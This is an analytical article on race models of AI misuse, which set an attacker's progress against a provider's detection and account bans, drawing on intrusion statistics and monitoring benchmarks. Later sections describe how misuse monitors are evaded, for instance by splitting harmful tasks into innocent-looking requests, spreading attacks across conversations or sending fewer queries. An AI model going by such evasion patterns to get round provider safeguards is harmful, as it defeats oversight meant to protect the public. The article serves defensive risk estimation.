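# Race models of AI misuse: attacker progress against detection and account bans

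## The two clocks: what a race model of misuse contains

A race model of AI misuse is a probability model of a contest between a person who wants help with something harmful and the company whose AI system they are using. The person needs time to get enough help, and the company needs time to notice and cut off access. Both times are uncertain, and the model's main output is the probability that the person gets enough help before losing access. Most of the mathematics comes from older work on intruders and terrorist plots.

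In May 2026, for example, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, discovered that a researcher outside the United States was using Claude for work on avian influenza, including how the virus adapts to mammals. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the researcher was in a region where the company does not offer its service and had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic banned the account. It does not assert that the researcher meant harm, and it judged that the help was mostly clerical because its classifiers (automatic filters that block certain content) had confined the work to its weakest models.

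Suppose, though, that the researcher had been planning an attack. The project would have advanced during those weeks while the provider accumulated evidence, and the value of the ban would have depended on how far the project had got when the provider imposed it.

### Completion, detection and enforcement

Both clocks start at the attacker's first misuse of the model ("attacker" here covers anyone who misuses it, whatever the project). The *completion time*, $C$, runs until the attacker has all the help they need. The *detection time*, $D$, runs until the provider has a signal it can act on. Between that signal and the moment the attacker's access has actually ended lies the *enforcement delay*, $E$. Detection time plus enforcement delay is the *ban time*, and the *completion probability* is the chance that the completion time is shorter than the ban time:

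$$P(C < D + E)$$

A provider usually needs more than one odd message before it can act. *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the usual path. A user keeps making requests that an input filter blocks, and the provider flags that user as high-risk. It may then warn them, temporarily reduce their access or ban them. Detection therefore takes time even when the filter works on every request.

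Enforcement takes time too. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a cyber-espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the company then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. For the last of those accounts, the enforcement delay may have lasted most of the ten days. A banned operator may also return. In another of its 2026 cases, Anthropic banned every account it had linked to a platform that gave scientists covert access to Claude, and the operator returned within days.

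The completion clock stops when the attacker has the help, which may be long before any harm. Someone with a full set of instructions can still fail to carry them out, or the police may stop them first, so a 25% probability of completion is not a 25% chance of disaster. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper from the company Bud Ecosystem, instead runs this clock until harmful impact and asks whether detection and mitigation are both complete before then. The earlier endpoint is the natural choice for an AI provider, since a ban can stop further help but cannot take back an answer the attacker has already saved.

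Different safeguards act on different clocks. Refusals and filters lengthen the completion time by slowing the attacker, and monitoring shortens the detection time. The influenza case had some of both, since the filters kept the researcher on weak models and the investigation ended their access.

### Hazard and the exponential time

Computing a completion probability requires describing an uncertain duration, and statisticians have two standard ways to do this. The first is the *survival function*, $S(t) = P(T > t)$, the chance that the event has not happened by time $t$. For detection, it is the chance that an attacker is still undetected on day $t$, which starts at 1 and falls over time.

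The second is the *hazard*, $h(t)$, which is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Few people die at the age of 100 because few live that long, but the hazard of death at 100 is very high because it is calculated only among those still alive. A hazard is a rate, so its value depends on the unit of time and can exceed 1. For example, a hazard of 0.1 per day equals 3 per 30-day month.

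Either description gives the other. In each short interval the hazard removes a fraction of those who are left, and all these small removals compound to

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right)$$

If the hazard is a constant, $g$, this becomes $S(t) = e^{-gt}$, and the duration is an *exponential time* with mean $1/g$. With a detection hazard of 0.1 per day, the mean detection time is 10 days, but exponential times vary widely. The provider catches half of all attackers within about 7 days, while 5% are still undetected after 30.

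They are also memoryless. The chance of lasting another $t$ days after already lasting $s$ days is $S(s+t)/S(s) = e^{-gt}$, which does not depend on $s$. An attacker who has gone undetected for three weeks is as likely to last another day as one who started this morning.

A constant hazard can be a fair first guess for detection. *Defense in Depth* (2019), a paper on how layers of defence delay an intruder, uses the exponential distribution for detection, arguing that it fits when there is no reason to think the attacker becomes more or less detectable over time. A constant hazard is harder to believe for the attacker's progress. Someone 25 days into what is typically a 30-day project has usually done most of the work, yet under a constant hazard the expected remaining time is still 30 days. The simplest model uses the assumption because it makes the arithmetic easy and gives a useful baseline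 for judging more realistic versions.

### The simplest race

Let completion have a constant hazard $a$ and detection a constant hazard $g$. Suppose the two clocks are independent and the ban takes effect at the moment of detection, so $E = 0$.

For the attacker to finish first at about time $t$, two things have to be true. The attacker finishes in a short interval $dt$ around $t$, which has probability $a e^{-at}\,dt$. And the provider has not yet detected them, which has probability $e^{-gt}$. Independence allows multiplying the two, and adding up over all possible finishing times gives

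$$P(C < D) = \int_0^\infty a e^{-at} e^{-gt}\,dt = \frac{a}{a+g}$$

The same result follows without the integral. While the race is on, the attacker's chance of finishing in the next minute and the provider's chance of detecting them in that minute are in the ratio $a$ to $g$. Both hazards are constant, so this ratio never changes, and the attacker finishes first with probability $a/(a+g)$.

From here on one example will recur. Its numbers are illustrative and come from no data: the mean completion time is 30 days and the mean detection time is 10 days. Then $a = 1/30$ and $g = 1/10$ per day, and

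$$\frac{1/30}{1/30 + 1/10} = \frac{1}{4}$$

The probability that an attacker finishes first is the mean detection time divided by the sum of the mean detection and completion times. Here that is 10/40, so a quarter of attackers finish first.

| Day (illustrative example) | Race still on | Attacker finished first | Provider detected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51.3% | 12.2% | 36.5% |
| 10 | 26.4% | 18.4% | 55.2% |
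| 20 | 6.9% | 23.3% | 69.8% |
| 30 | 1.8% | 24.5% | 73.6% |

Attackers finish before detection 25% of the time only because both times vary. Some attackers are quick, and some go unnoticed for a long while. If every attacker took exactly 30 days and every detection exactly 10, the provider would always win. Nearly half of the attackers who finish first do so by day 5. Those who finish first take 7.5 days on average, a quarter of the 30-day mean, because most slow attackers are caught before they finish.

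The completion probability depends only on the ratio of the two hazards. If a more capable model halves the mean completion time to 15 days, the probability rises to 40%, and the provider has to halve its mean detection time to get back to 25%. With the original 30-day completion time, reducing the probability from 25% to 5% requires a mean detection time of about 1.6 days, and reducing it to 1% requires about 7 hours.

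The outcome therefore depends heavily on how long the task takes. In one case Anthropic reported in 2026, a customer of an account reseller used Claude to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic does not claim that this customer intended harm either. But if a malicious project needed only an hour of help on average, a provider with a mean detection time of 10 days would lose the race more than 99% of the time. Bans can do little about help given in one sitting, so the provider has to rely on refusing or blocking the request.

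The formula is well known in computer security, where it is usually stated from the defender's side. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) gives the probability that the defender acts before the attacker's next step as $\lambda_D/(\lambda_D+\lambda)$, where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda$ are the defender's and attacker's rates of activity. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* works through a much faster example, in which the mean time is 50 seconds to harmful impact and 10 seconds to detection. If mitigation immediately follows detection, the defender prevents 83% of harms.

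That paper also warns against reading too much into the ratio, which it calls a race identity and not a strategic equilibrium. The model takes the two rates as inputs, but an attacker who learns how quickly bans come may slow down or spread the work out, which changes both rates. The assumption that the rates are independent is also doubtful, because an attacker who sends more requests per day probably makes faster progress and also gives the monitor more to notice.

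### Where the idea comes from

Engineers protecting nuclear sites were computing probabilities of this kind in the 1970s. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes a method from Sandia Laboratories for estimating the probability that a response comes in time to interrupt an intruder. The method is simple enough to run on a programmable hand-held calculator. The computer security version is called time-based security. In *When to Invest in Security?* (2017), the attacker needs time to compromise a system, and the defender needs time to detect the attack and then time to react. A later model in this line, *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), has an attacker taking steps at random moments while the defender is away for an exponentially distributed time.

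*Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010) uses the mathematics of waiting lines to model how undercover agents find and stop terrorist plots that are already under way. The closest work in AI is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which estimates how much safeguards, including account bans, reduce the harm that an AI assistant adds.

### Why a provider would want the number

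A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated setting. Its author starts from a broad claim, such as that an AI assistant does not raise a certain kind of risk above a set threshold, and breaks it down into narrower claims until a test or an expert can support each one. In Clymer and colleagues' example, two of the narrower claims are that the people hired to attack the safeguards are more competent than the novices they stand in for, and that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month of seeing the risk rise.

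Bans are one of the safeguards in that example. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. An argument that relies on such a safeguard has to show that it acts soon enough. The number of bans doesn't show this, because a provider could ban millions of accounts and still reach the few dangerous ones too late. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, with 42,000 bans overturned on appeal. These totals cover every kind of violation and don't include how long it took to ban each account.

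Clymer and colleagues make the same point about timing for the whole deployment. Their one-month limit, which they call arbitrary, is adequate if a novice needs months to cause large-scale harm, but too long if a newly discovered way around the safeguards lets someone do it in days. They leave threats that fast as an open question.

A completion probability would summarize the timing in one number that a provider could compare with a threshold. The UK's AI Security Institute, several of whose researchers worked on the example safety case, describes two related open questions in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which are what measures of a safeguard to use and what thresholds on them correspond to a given level of risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that some developers and outside researchers have begun looking for structured ways to turn safeguard tests into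 estimates of the remaining risk.

Few studies have applied race models to AI misuse, and much of the theory in the following sections is borrowed. Even quantitative work on misuse often leaves out time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds its estimates from the attacker's probability of success at each step of an attack, and these probabilities also account for evading defences. Clymer and colleagues include time, but they call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

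Researchers have only just started to measure timing. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) scores a monitor partly on whether it raises its flag within a set window of the conversation, and gives no credit for a flag before the window. In a sample of 21 early flags examined in the paper, many fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and one came before the conversation had any harmful content. In a race model, an earlier flag on a real attacker can only help the provider. But a monitor tuned to flag very early will also flag people who are not attackers, a drawback that the benchmark accounts for and the two clocks leave out.

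## How attacker progress is modelled

The simplest race model gives the attacker a constant hazard of finishing, so work already done does not shorten the expected time remaining. Two other models take earlier work into account. In a *stage model*, the attacker must finish several steps in order, each taking a random amount of time. In an *accumulation model*, the attacker collects help piece by piece until the total reaches a threshold.

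The choice of model affects what an observer can infer from the time an attacker has already spent. If the running example's 30-day project consists of five equal stages, an attacker who has worked for 25 days without finishing the project has probably finished some of the stages, and the expected time remaining is about 13 days, compared with 30 days under a constant hazard. In an accumulation model, the 25 days are only evidence of how much help the attacker has collected, and a provider that can read the conversations has better evidence of that.

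### The stage model

The project has $k$ stages, and the time each takes is exponentially distributed with rate $s$, so a stage lasts $1/s$ days on average. Setting $s = k/30$ per day keeps the mean project time at 30 days. Detection still has a constant hazard of $g = 0.1$ per day, and a ban still takes effect immediately.

Because the detection clock has no memory, every new stage starts a fresh race. The attacker wins the race for a single stage with probability $s/(s+g)$, as in the one-stage model, and has to win all $k$ of them to finish the project:

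$$P(C < D) = \left(\frac{s}{s+g}\right)^k$$

With two stages, $s$ is 1/15 per day, so the attacker gets through each stage undetected 40% of the time and through both 16% of the time. With three stages, the attacker gets through each one undetected 50% of the time and through all three 12.5% of the time.

| Equal stages (illustrative example) | Would finish within 10 days if nobody stopped them | Completion probability |
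|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 25% |
| 2 | 14% | 16% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| Exactly 30 days, no variation | 0% | 5.0% |

Attackers take 30 days on average in every row, but the rows differ in how many attackers finish very quickly, and those who beat the provider are mostly the fast ones. An attacker who must complete five stages can't finish on the first afternoon through a single stroke of luck. Their hazard of finishing starts at zero and rises to about 0.01 per day on day 10 and about 0.07 per day on day 30, while a one-stage attacker's hazard is 0.033 per day throughout.

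The last row follows from a formula that covers any pattern of completion times, as long as detection has a constant hazard and the two clocks are independent. An attacker who needs $c$ days stays undetected that long with probability $e^{-gc}$. Averaging over all attackers gives

$$P(C < D) = E\left[e^{-gC}\right]$$

The curve $e^{-gc}$ drops steeply at first and then flattens out, so making one attacker ten days faster raises the average completion probability more than making another ten days slower lowers it. For a given mean time, any variation between attackers therefore raises the average. The minimum, here $e^{-3}$ or 5.0%, occurs when all attackers take the same time.

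The completion probability can also be much higher than 25%. Suppose every attacker has a constant hazard of completion, but the mean completion time is 5 days for half of them and 55 days for the other half. The overall mean is again 30 days, but the completion probability is 41%. An analyst who knows only the mean cannot tell this population from one in which the attackers win 5% of the time.

Real stages differ in length. If stage $i$ takes $m_i$ days on average, the attacker gets through it undetected with probability $1/(1+gm_i)$, and the completion probability is the product of these terms. A project with one stage of 26 days and four of one day each has a 19% chance of completion, which is closer to the one-stage result than to the 9.5% for five equal stages. The completion probability therefore depends mainly on how many stages take up a substantial share of the time.

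An analyst can always lower the calculated probability by splitting the task into more sub-steps, say 20, but the lower figure is right only if the sub-steps take independent amounts of time. Often they won't, since a skilled attacker is likely to be quick at all of them. In the extreme case, where every stage takes the same random time as the others, the five-stage project behaves exactly like a one-stage project and the probability returns to 25%.

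### Help that accumulates

Some projects have steps that can be done in any order. The attacker needs a certain amount of help, and each useful answer supplies part of it. If useful answers come at a constant rate and all have the same value, needing any five of them is mathematically the same as having five equal stages, so the completion probability is again 9.5%.

Answers vary in value, though. Keep one useful answer every six days on average, but let the amount of help in each follow an exponential distribution, and set the threshold so that the attacker needs five answers on average. The number they need is then one plus a Poisson variable with a mean of 4. Write $p = s/(s+g) = 0.625$ for the chance that the next useful answer comes before detection. The completion probability is

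$$p\,e^{-4(1-p)} \approx 13.9\%$$

The probability is higher than 9.5% because a single answer occasionally supplies most of what the attacker wanted. If help instead comes steadily in tiny pieces, the completion time hardly varies and the probability falls towards 5.0%.

The idea that attackers gain gradually is old in computer security. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) planned an experiment in which students would try to break into a working computer network. They noted that an attacker gains from each successful breach and also continuously, by learning about the system, and they proposed to track both. An accumulation model of AI misuse similarly records partial progress, such as when an attacker has collected four fifths of the help they need before being banned.

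### Evidence from computer intrusions

Nobody has published a set of completion times for people misusing AI models. The nearest substitute is data on how long people take to break into computers, but using it requires choosing a unit. Olovsson and colleagues argued against elapsed time, because hours in which nobody is attacking don't measure how well a system resists attack. They preferred *effort*, which would combine the attacker's working time with their skill, experience and money. The choice of unit also matters for AI misuse. Someone who works only at weekends may need 30 calendar days for a project that takes eight days of work. If an analyst measures this person's progress in working days but detection in calendar days, they will overestimate the chance that the project is finished before it is detected.

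The best-known experiment supports a constant hazard, within limits. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, report that twelve pairs of students attacked a computer system and achieved 59 breaches. The paper divides an attacker's work into a learning phase, a standard attack phase and an innovative phase. Most breaches came in the standard phase, and the times between them were consistent with an exponential distribution, as a constant hazard implies.

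A sample of 59 is too small to rule out moderate departures from that distribution, so the statistical test only weakly supports it. The larger problem for a race model is the learning phase. A companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes breaches during that phase to luck. An attacker who starts from nothing therefore has a slow period before the constant hazard applies, so the time from first attempt to first success is not exponential even if the later intervals are. In the running example, ten days of learning followed by an exponential time with a mean of 20 days keeps the overall mean at 30 days but lowers the completion probability to 12.3%, about half the original figure.

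*A large-scale study of the time required to compromise a computer system* (Holm, 2014) analysed 203,025 detected intrusions on 261,757 machines. A log-normal distribution fitted the times between intrusions better than an exponential distribution did, and a Pareto distribution fitted the time to a machine's first intrusion better. Both have long tails, with many short durations and a few extremely long ones. A Pareto hazard also falls with time, so the longer a machine has gone without an intrusion, the less likely it is to suffer one the next day.

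The falling hazard in Holm's data doesn't contradict a stage model, in which the hazard rises as the attacker makes progress, because the two describe different things. Holm's intrusions were mostly malware infections detected by security software, and the data record how long each machine went without one. Nobody knows when, or whether, a particular person started working towards infecting a given machine, since much malware spreads to whatever machines it can reach. Some users also take far more risks than others. Even if each user's hazard is constant, the hazard across all users falls over time, because the machines still clean after a year belong mostly to careful users.

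Detected infections are therefore good evidence against applying one constant hazard to a whole population. But they provide little evidence about how a planned campaign progresses, where someone has a goal and a starting date and must complete several steps in order. They also leave out every intrusion the software missed, and a careful planner's intrusions are presumably more likely to be missed. Kaplan's work on the durations of terrorist plots is a closer match for planned campaigns than malware is.

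A race model may need both a rising and a falling hazard. Each attacker's hazard can rise as they work through the stages, while attackers differ so much in skill that the hazard for the whole group falls over time, as it did for Holm's machines.

### Time to compromise

*Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) was one of the earliest attempts to calculate how long an attacker would take to compromise a system, based on the attacker's skill and circumstances. It came from Idaho National Laboratory, which needed to know how much a set of security fixes had improved an industrial control system. The model distinguishes three situations, called processes.

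In the quickest case, the component has a known weakness and the attacker already has a tool that exploits it. The model gives this case a mean of one working day. If the component has known weaknesses but the attacker has no tool, they try one weakness after another, looking for a tool or writing one. Each try takes 5.8 days on average. If none of the known weaknesses is usable, the attacker has to wait for a new one or discover one themselves. New weaknesses appear about every 30 days, and less skilled attackers wait longer because they can use fewer of them.

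The expected time to compromise is a weighted average of the three:

$$T = P_1 t_1 + (1-P_1)(1-u)\,t_2 + (1-P_1)\,u\,t_3$$

Here $P_1$ is the probability that the attacker has a ready tool, $u$ is the probability that no known weakness is usable, and $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ are the mean times in the three situations. In the model, a novice has 50 ready tools and can use 15% of known weaknesses, while an expert has 450 tools and can use all known weaknesses.

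For a component with 20 known weaknesses, these formulas give a mean time of about 33 days for a novice and about 3 days for an expert. The 3.5% of novices who have to wait for a new weakness wait more than six months on average. Their waiting accounts for a fifth of the 33 days, so the mean is again a poor guide to how many attackers are fast.

The model describes an attacker's time with a beta distribution with a fixed maximum if the attacker has a ready tool, a gamma distribution if the attacker has to find or write one, and an exponential distribution if the attacker is waiting for something outside their control. The first two distributions therefore describe work and the third describes waiting, which seems a sensible division for AI misuse too.

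Most of the inputs are rough. McQueen and colleagues say they chose the one-day figure somewhat arbitrarily, and the skill fractions come from one expert's judgement of 20 weaknesses. A later version of the model shows how much such choices matter. In *Estimating Time-To-Compromise for Industrial Control System Attack Techniques Through Vulnerability Data*, Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt (2023) replaced the inputs with newer data specific to industrial systems. For one technique against an operator's control screen, they estimate that an expert needs 6 days and a novice 2,501 days, or nearly seven years. The novice takes more than 400 times as long as the expert, compared with 11 times in the example above, partly because a novice in the newer version can use only 5% of weaknesses.

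These formulas take skill as an input, which is useful for a race model because an AI model that helps a novice has roughly the same effect as a higher skill level. If the AI gave the novice in the example the abilities that the 2005 model assigns to an intermediate attacker, the novice's mean time would fall from 33 days to a little over 6.

### Stages with measured detection

In *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (2021), Outkin, Schulz and colleagues built a stage model that also includes the defender. The attacker moves through nine states, from the start of the attack to being ready to interfere with the controls of an electricity grid. Each hour, the attacker advances to the next state, stays put, or fails and returns to the start. Detection at any point also sends the attacker back to the start.

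The model by Outkin and colleagues is the stage race in discrete time. In one of its nine states, the attacker has a 47% chance per hour of advancing and a 25% chance of being sent back. Nothing happens in the other 28% of hours, so they don't affect the odds of advancing before being sent back. Those odds are 47/(47+25), or 65%, which is the formula $s/(s+g)$ with hourly probabilities in place of hazards. Multiplying the corresponding figures for all the states gives about 4%, which is the chance of succeeding without a setback that Outkin and colleagues report.

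Those hourly probabilities came from published research and expert opinion. For a second version of the model, Outkin and colleagues used test results from MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. MITRE had imitated the methods of a known hacking group and recorded which of twelve companies' security products detected each step. The researchers used the share of products that detected a step as the probability of detecting it, and compared three defenders. The attacker got through unimpeded about 80% of the time against a defender who responded only to unmistakable signs of an attack, about 10% against one who also followed up specific alerts, and about 6% against one who followed up vague alerts as well.

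The most capable defender did worse against an attacker that chose different steps. That attacker succeeded unimpeded about 20% of the time, even though the defender had a better chance of catching it in the final state (67% instead of 42%). The researchers conclude that making a single step difficult is not enough and that defenders should spread their effort across the attack.

The percentages have two limitations. MITRE's tests show whether a product noticed a step but not how long an attacker would spend on it, so the second version measures progress in steps, not days. Similarly, a provider that tests its misuse monitor on sample conversations learns how often the monitor flags a given kind of request, but needs separate information about how quickly attackers make such requests. The calculation also multiplies the detection figures as if the steps were independent. But a real defender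 has one product, and if it misses one step, it may well miss similar ones. If misses cluster in this way, some defenders stop nearly every attack and others almost none, and attackers' average chance of going undetected can be well above the calculated figure.

### When AI speeds up only some stages

An AI model may cut a week of reading and planning to an hour but do little to speed up work that requires hands and equipment. *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2006) describes a similarly uneven effect when defenders try to slow an attacker down. It models an attack as a path through a network of stages and adds up the expected times along the path. Security fixes removed 86% of the system's known weaknesses but raised the attacker's estimated total time by only about 3% to 30%, because they barely affected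 the quickest route and left some of its stages unchanged.

It therefore matters which stage AI speeds up. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) start from this idea in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, identified seven typical kinds of attack, and looked for the bottlenecks in each, meaning the stages that have traditionally taken attackers the most time, money or expertise. They argue that the main danger is AI sharply reducing what these bottlenecks require. The stage model's results are consistent with this. In the project with one 26-day stage and four one-day stages, halving the long stage raises the completion probability from 19% to 30%, while removing all four short stages raises it only to 28%.

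AI can also help attackers without saving time, by making permanent failure less likely. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers this kind of help, among others, and finds that AI helps more with gaining initial access, running malicious code and causing the final damage than with the other eleven types of step in MITRE's catalogue. Success probabilities are easy to add to a stage model. If one attacker in five gives up or fails permanently at each of five equal stages, only a third could ever finish, and the 9.5% completion probability drops to 3.1%. An AI model that halved the failure rate at every stage, without making any stage faster, would raise the probability to 5.6%.

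The best evidence on physical work comes from a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers switched off.

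Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group finished the core tasks, a difference well within chance. But the AI group successfully grew cells about six days sooner on average, counting only time within the trial. A larger share of the AI group also reached the intermediate step in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The AI group sent in their first orders for materials faster, but ordered the *correct* materials no more often than the internet group. A race model based on this trial would therefore include a good deal of uplift if it were built from the early stages, but none if it used only the final completion rate.

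The trial fits a stage model imperfectly. Participants could work on some tasks in parallel, in which case the total time depends on the slowest task, not the sum. About 94% had not finished when the trial ended, so their completion times are known only to exceed eight weeks. Some would have finished in the ninth week and others never, and the mean depends heavily on how many are in each group.

Even with good estimates of the laboratory time, a modeller has to decide whether to count it on the completion clock. Laboratory work counts if the attacker must do it before they know what to ask next, but not if it comes after the last request for help. Suppose, again for illustration, that a project has two desk stages averaging five days each and 20 days of laboratory work. A better AI model that makes the desk work ten times faster shortens the time on the clock from 30 days to 21 if the laboratory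 work counts, and from ten days to one if it doesn't.

| Place of the laboratory work (illustrative example) | Completion probability before | Completion probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two desk stages | 15% | 30% |
| After the last request for help | 44% | 91% |

If the laboratory work falls between the requests, the attacker has to remain undetected through those 20 days, so even instant desk work could not raise the completion probability above 33%. If it comes after the last request, the provider's race is over after a day of desk work on average, and the laboratory work protects the public only by giving others, such as the police, time to step in.

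The ceiling also depends on whether the provider can still detect the attacker during the laboratory work. An attacker who sends no messages for 20 days gives a monitor no new messages to check, and if the detection hazard falls to zero in that period, the figures in the bottom row apply.

Hong and colleagues report that novices in the trial sent an average of 23 prompts per person per day, which suggests that inexperienced people keep asking for help while they work. However, these novices had nothing to fear from asking, and someone worried about a ban might send prompts at a different rate.

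It is uncertain how long physical work will remain the slow part. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it at the bench. In the Active Site trial, though, some of the difficulty came from incorrect advice rather than a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, and found that the models had often given such advice. The 2026 models they tested were more accurate. Time lost to a wrong answer looks like slow laboratory work in the trial's data, but a better model can remove that delay.

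## How detection time is modelled

The running example sets the detection hazard at 0.1 per day, regardless of how much the attacker does that day. This suits some ways of finding an attacker, such as a monthly audit or a tip from another company. But most monitoring is done by software that scans messages, and each message the attacker sends is another chance to detect them, so the natural unit for this kind of monitoring is the query.

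### Detection per query

Suppose an attacker needs $N$ queries to get all their help, and the monitor catches each query with probability $p$, independently of the others. The attacker escapes detection only if the monitor misses all $N$:

$$P(\text{escape}) = (1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is 1%, an attacker who needs 30 queries escapes 74% of the time, and one who needs 300 escapes 4.9% of the time.

If each query has a probability $p$ of being detected, an attacker who sends $r$ queries a day faces a detection hazard of about $rp$ per day. Ten queries a day at 1% each give the hazard of 0.1 per day used in the running example, and a project of exactly 30 days then takes 300 queries. The attacker's chance of finishing undetected is $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%, when calculated by query, and $e^{-3}$, or 5.0%, when calculated by day.

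The two kinds of detection give different results when the attacker's pace changes. If the attacker sends the same 300 queries in three days, the monitor still has a 4.9% chance of missing the attacker, but a provider that relied on audits and tips would have a 74% chance. If a provider uses both and they work independently, the probability that the attacker escapes detection is the product of the two escape probabilities.

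Under per-query detection, attackers can improve their chance of escape by using fewer queries, but not by working faster. If a better model gives in one answer what used to take two, the project needs 150 queries instead of 300, and the escape probability rises from 4.9% to 22%, even if the project takes just as many days.

### Why weak detection might be enough

In AI safety, the formula supports an optimistic argument about biological weapons. The argument assumes that people without expert training would need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, and so at least hundreds of queries. Suppose the provider has enough reviewers to check only one harmless query in a thousand, and that a monitor set to flag harmless queries at that rate catches only 5% of a competent attacker's queries. Over 100 queries, the chance of missing every one is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, so the provider catches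 99.4% of such attackers before they finish.

A monitor that misses 19 out of 20 harmful queries would be good enough if a single detection leads to a ban and identity checks keep the attacker from coming back. Meeting that standard is much easier than building a model that nobody can trick into helping.

The conclusion depends heavily on $N$, the number of queries the attacker needs. With the same monitor, which has a 5% chance of catching each query, an attacker who needs 30 queries escapes detection 21% of the time, and one who needs ten escapes 60% of the time. If a future model can supply the crucial idea in a few answers, the conclusion no longer holds.

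*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that the tasks AI agents can finish without help have been getting longer quickly. One instruction may therefore now replace a long exchange, which complicates counting by user messages. But the agent still carries out the task in many steps, and a monitor can check each one, so part of the argument still holds if we count the agent's steps instead.

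### When one miss predicts the next

The argument treats the 100 queries as independent. But the same monitor reads every query about the same project, so its misses can cluster, as they can across the steps of a computer attack.

*Defense in Depth* models dependence between the failures of security layers, and the same method can be applied to repeated queries. If a single layer fails with probability $m$, the paper multiplies the probability of each further failure by a dependence factor $f$, so that all $n$ layers fail with probability $f^{\,n-1}m^n$. In the biological example, each query goes undetected with probability $m = 0.95$, and there are $n = 100$ queries. A factor of 1.02 lowers the chance of catching each query after the first from 5% to 3.1% and raises the escape probability from 0.6% to 4.2%. With a factor of 1.04, the chance of catching each later query is 1.2% and the escape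 probability is 29%.

In the extreme case, the monitor catches every query from 5% of attackers and no query from the other 95%. It still catches 5% of queries on average, but 95% of attackers escape. A 5% catch rate measured on isolated queries is therefore compatible with any escape probability from 0.6% to 95%. Narrowing the range requires testing the monitor on whole projects.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) compared detectors on 336 cases that mixed ordinary chatbot use with attacks spread over separate conversations. A detector that judged each conversation by itself caught 44.6% of the attacks, even though it had several chances at each one. The researchers say it missed the rest because no single conversation in such an attack looks harmful.

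Their own detector, also called Magnet, keeps one record per user. Experts first list the components each kind of attack requires. Magnet then notes which components the model's answers supply in each conversation and flags the user once they have collected a set share of the list. It caught 75.0% of the attacks, and its flags were almost as reliable as those of the simpler detector.

When Isak and Dressman repeated one session of an attack 25 times, Magnet's catch rate was 66%, compared with 73% without the repetition. If every query gave an independent chance of detection, the extra sessions should have pushed the rate close to 100%. Magnet ignores repeats by design, but more generally, a query that reveals nothing new about the user shouldn't count towards $N$. The test covered only two kinds of harm and assumed that each attacker used one account.

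Magnet also makes detection time depend on the attacker's progress. In the accumulation model, each useful answer moves the attacker closer to completion, and under Magnet it also moves the detector closer to its threshold. If Magnet flags users when they reach half the list of components and the ban is immediate, no attacker whose components it recognises can finish before being banned. The completion probability is then roughly the share of attackers whose components it fails to recognise, however fast they work.

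Context also helps monitors within a single conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* tested monitors on conversations in which a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. With false alarms capped at 10% of harmless conversations, a monitor given the whole conversation so far flagged 96% of the harmful ones, compared with 78% for a monitor given only the current message.

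The 22% that the first monitor missed are hard to interpret. A longer conversation might have exposed them, as the per-query formula assumes, or the monitor might not have flagged any message, however many there were. The benchmark paper also warns that a good score does not show how well a monitor would detect someone deliberately trying to evade it.

### Suspicion that builds up

Because single messages are often weak evidence, some detectors add up evidence across messages and raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a risk score for conversations in which a user gradually leads a chatbot towards a harmful answer. On average, five filters that judged each turn separately raised the alarm between 0.07 and 0.89 turns after the harmful answer, while SafeDream raised it a little more than one turn before.

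This lead comes only partly from adding up the scores. SafeDream also simulates how the conversation might continue, and when Yan and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that the simulation was the main source of early warnings. Adding up the scores mattered most for avoiding false alarms.

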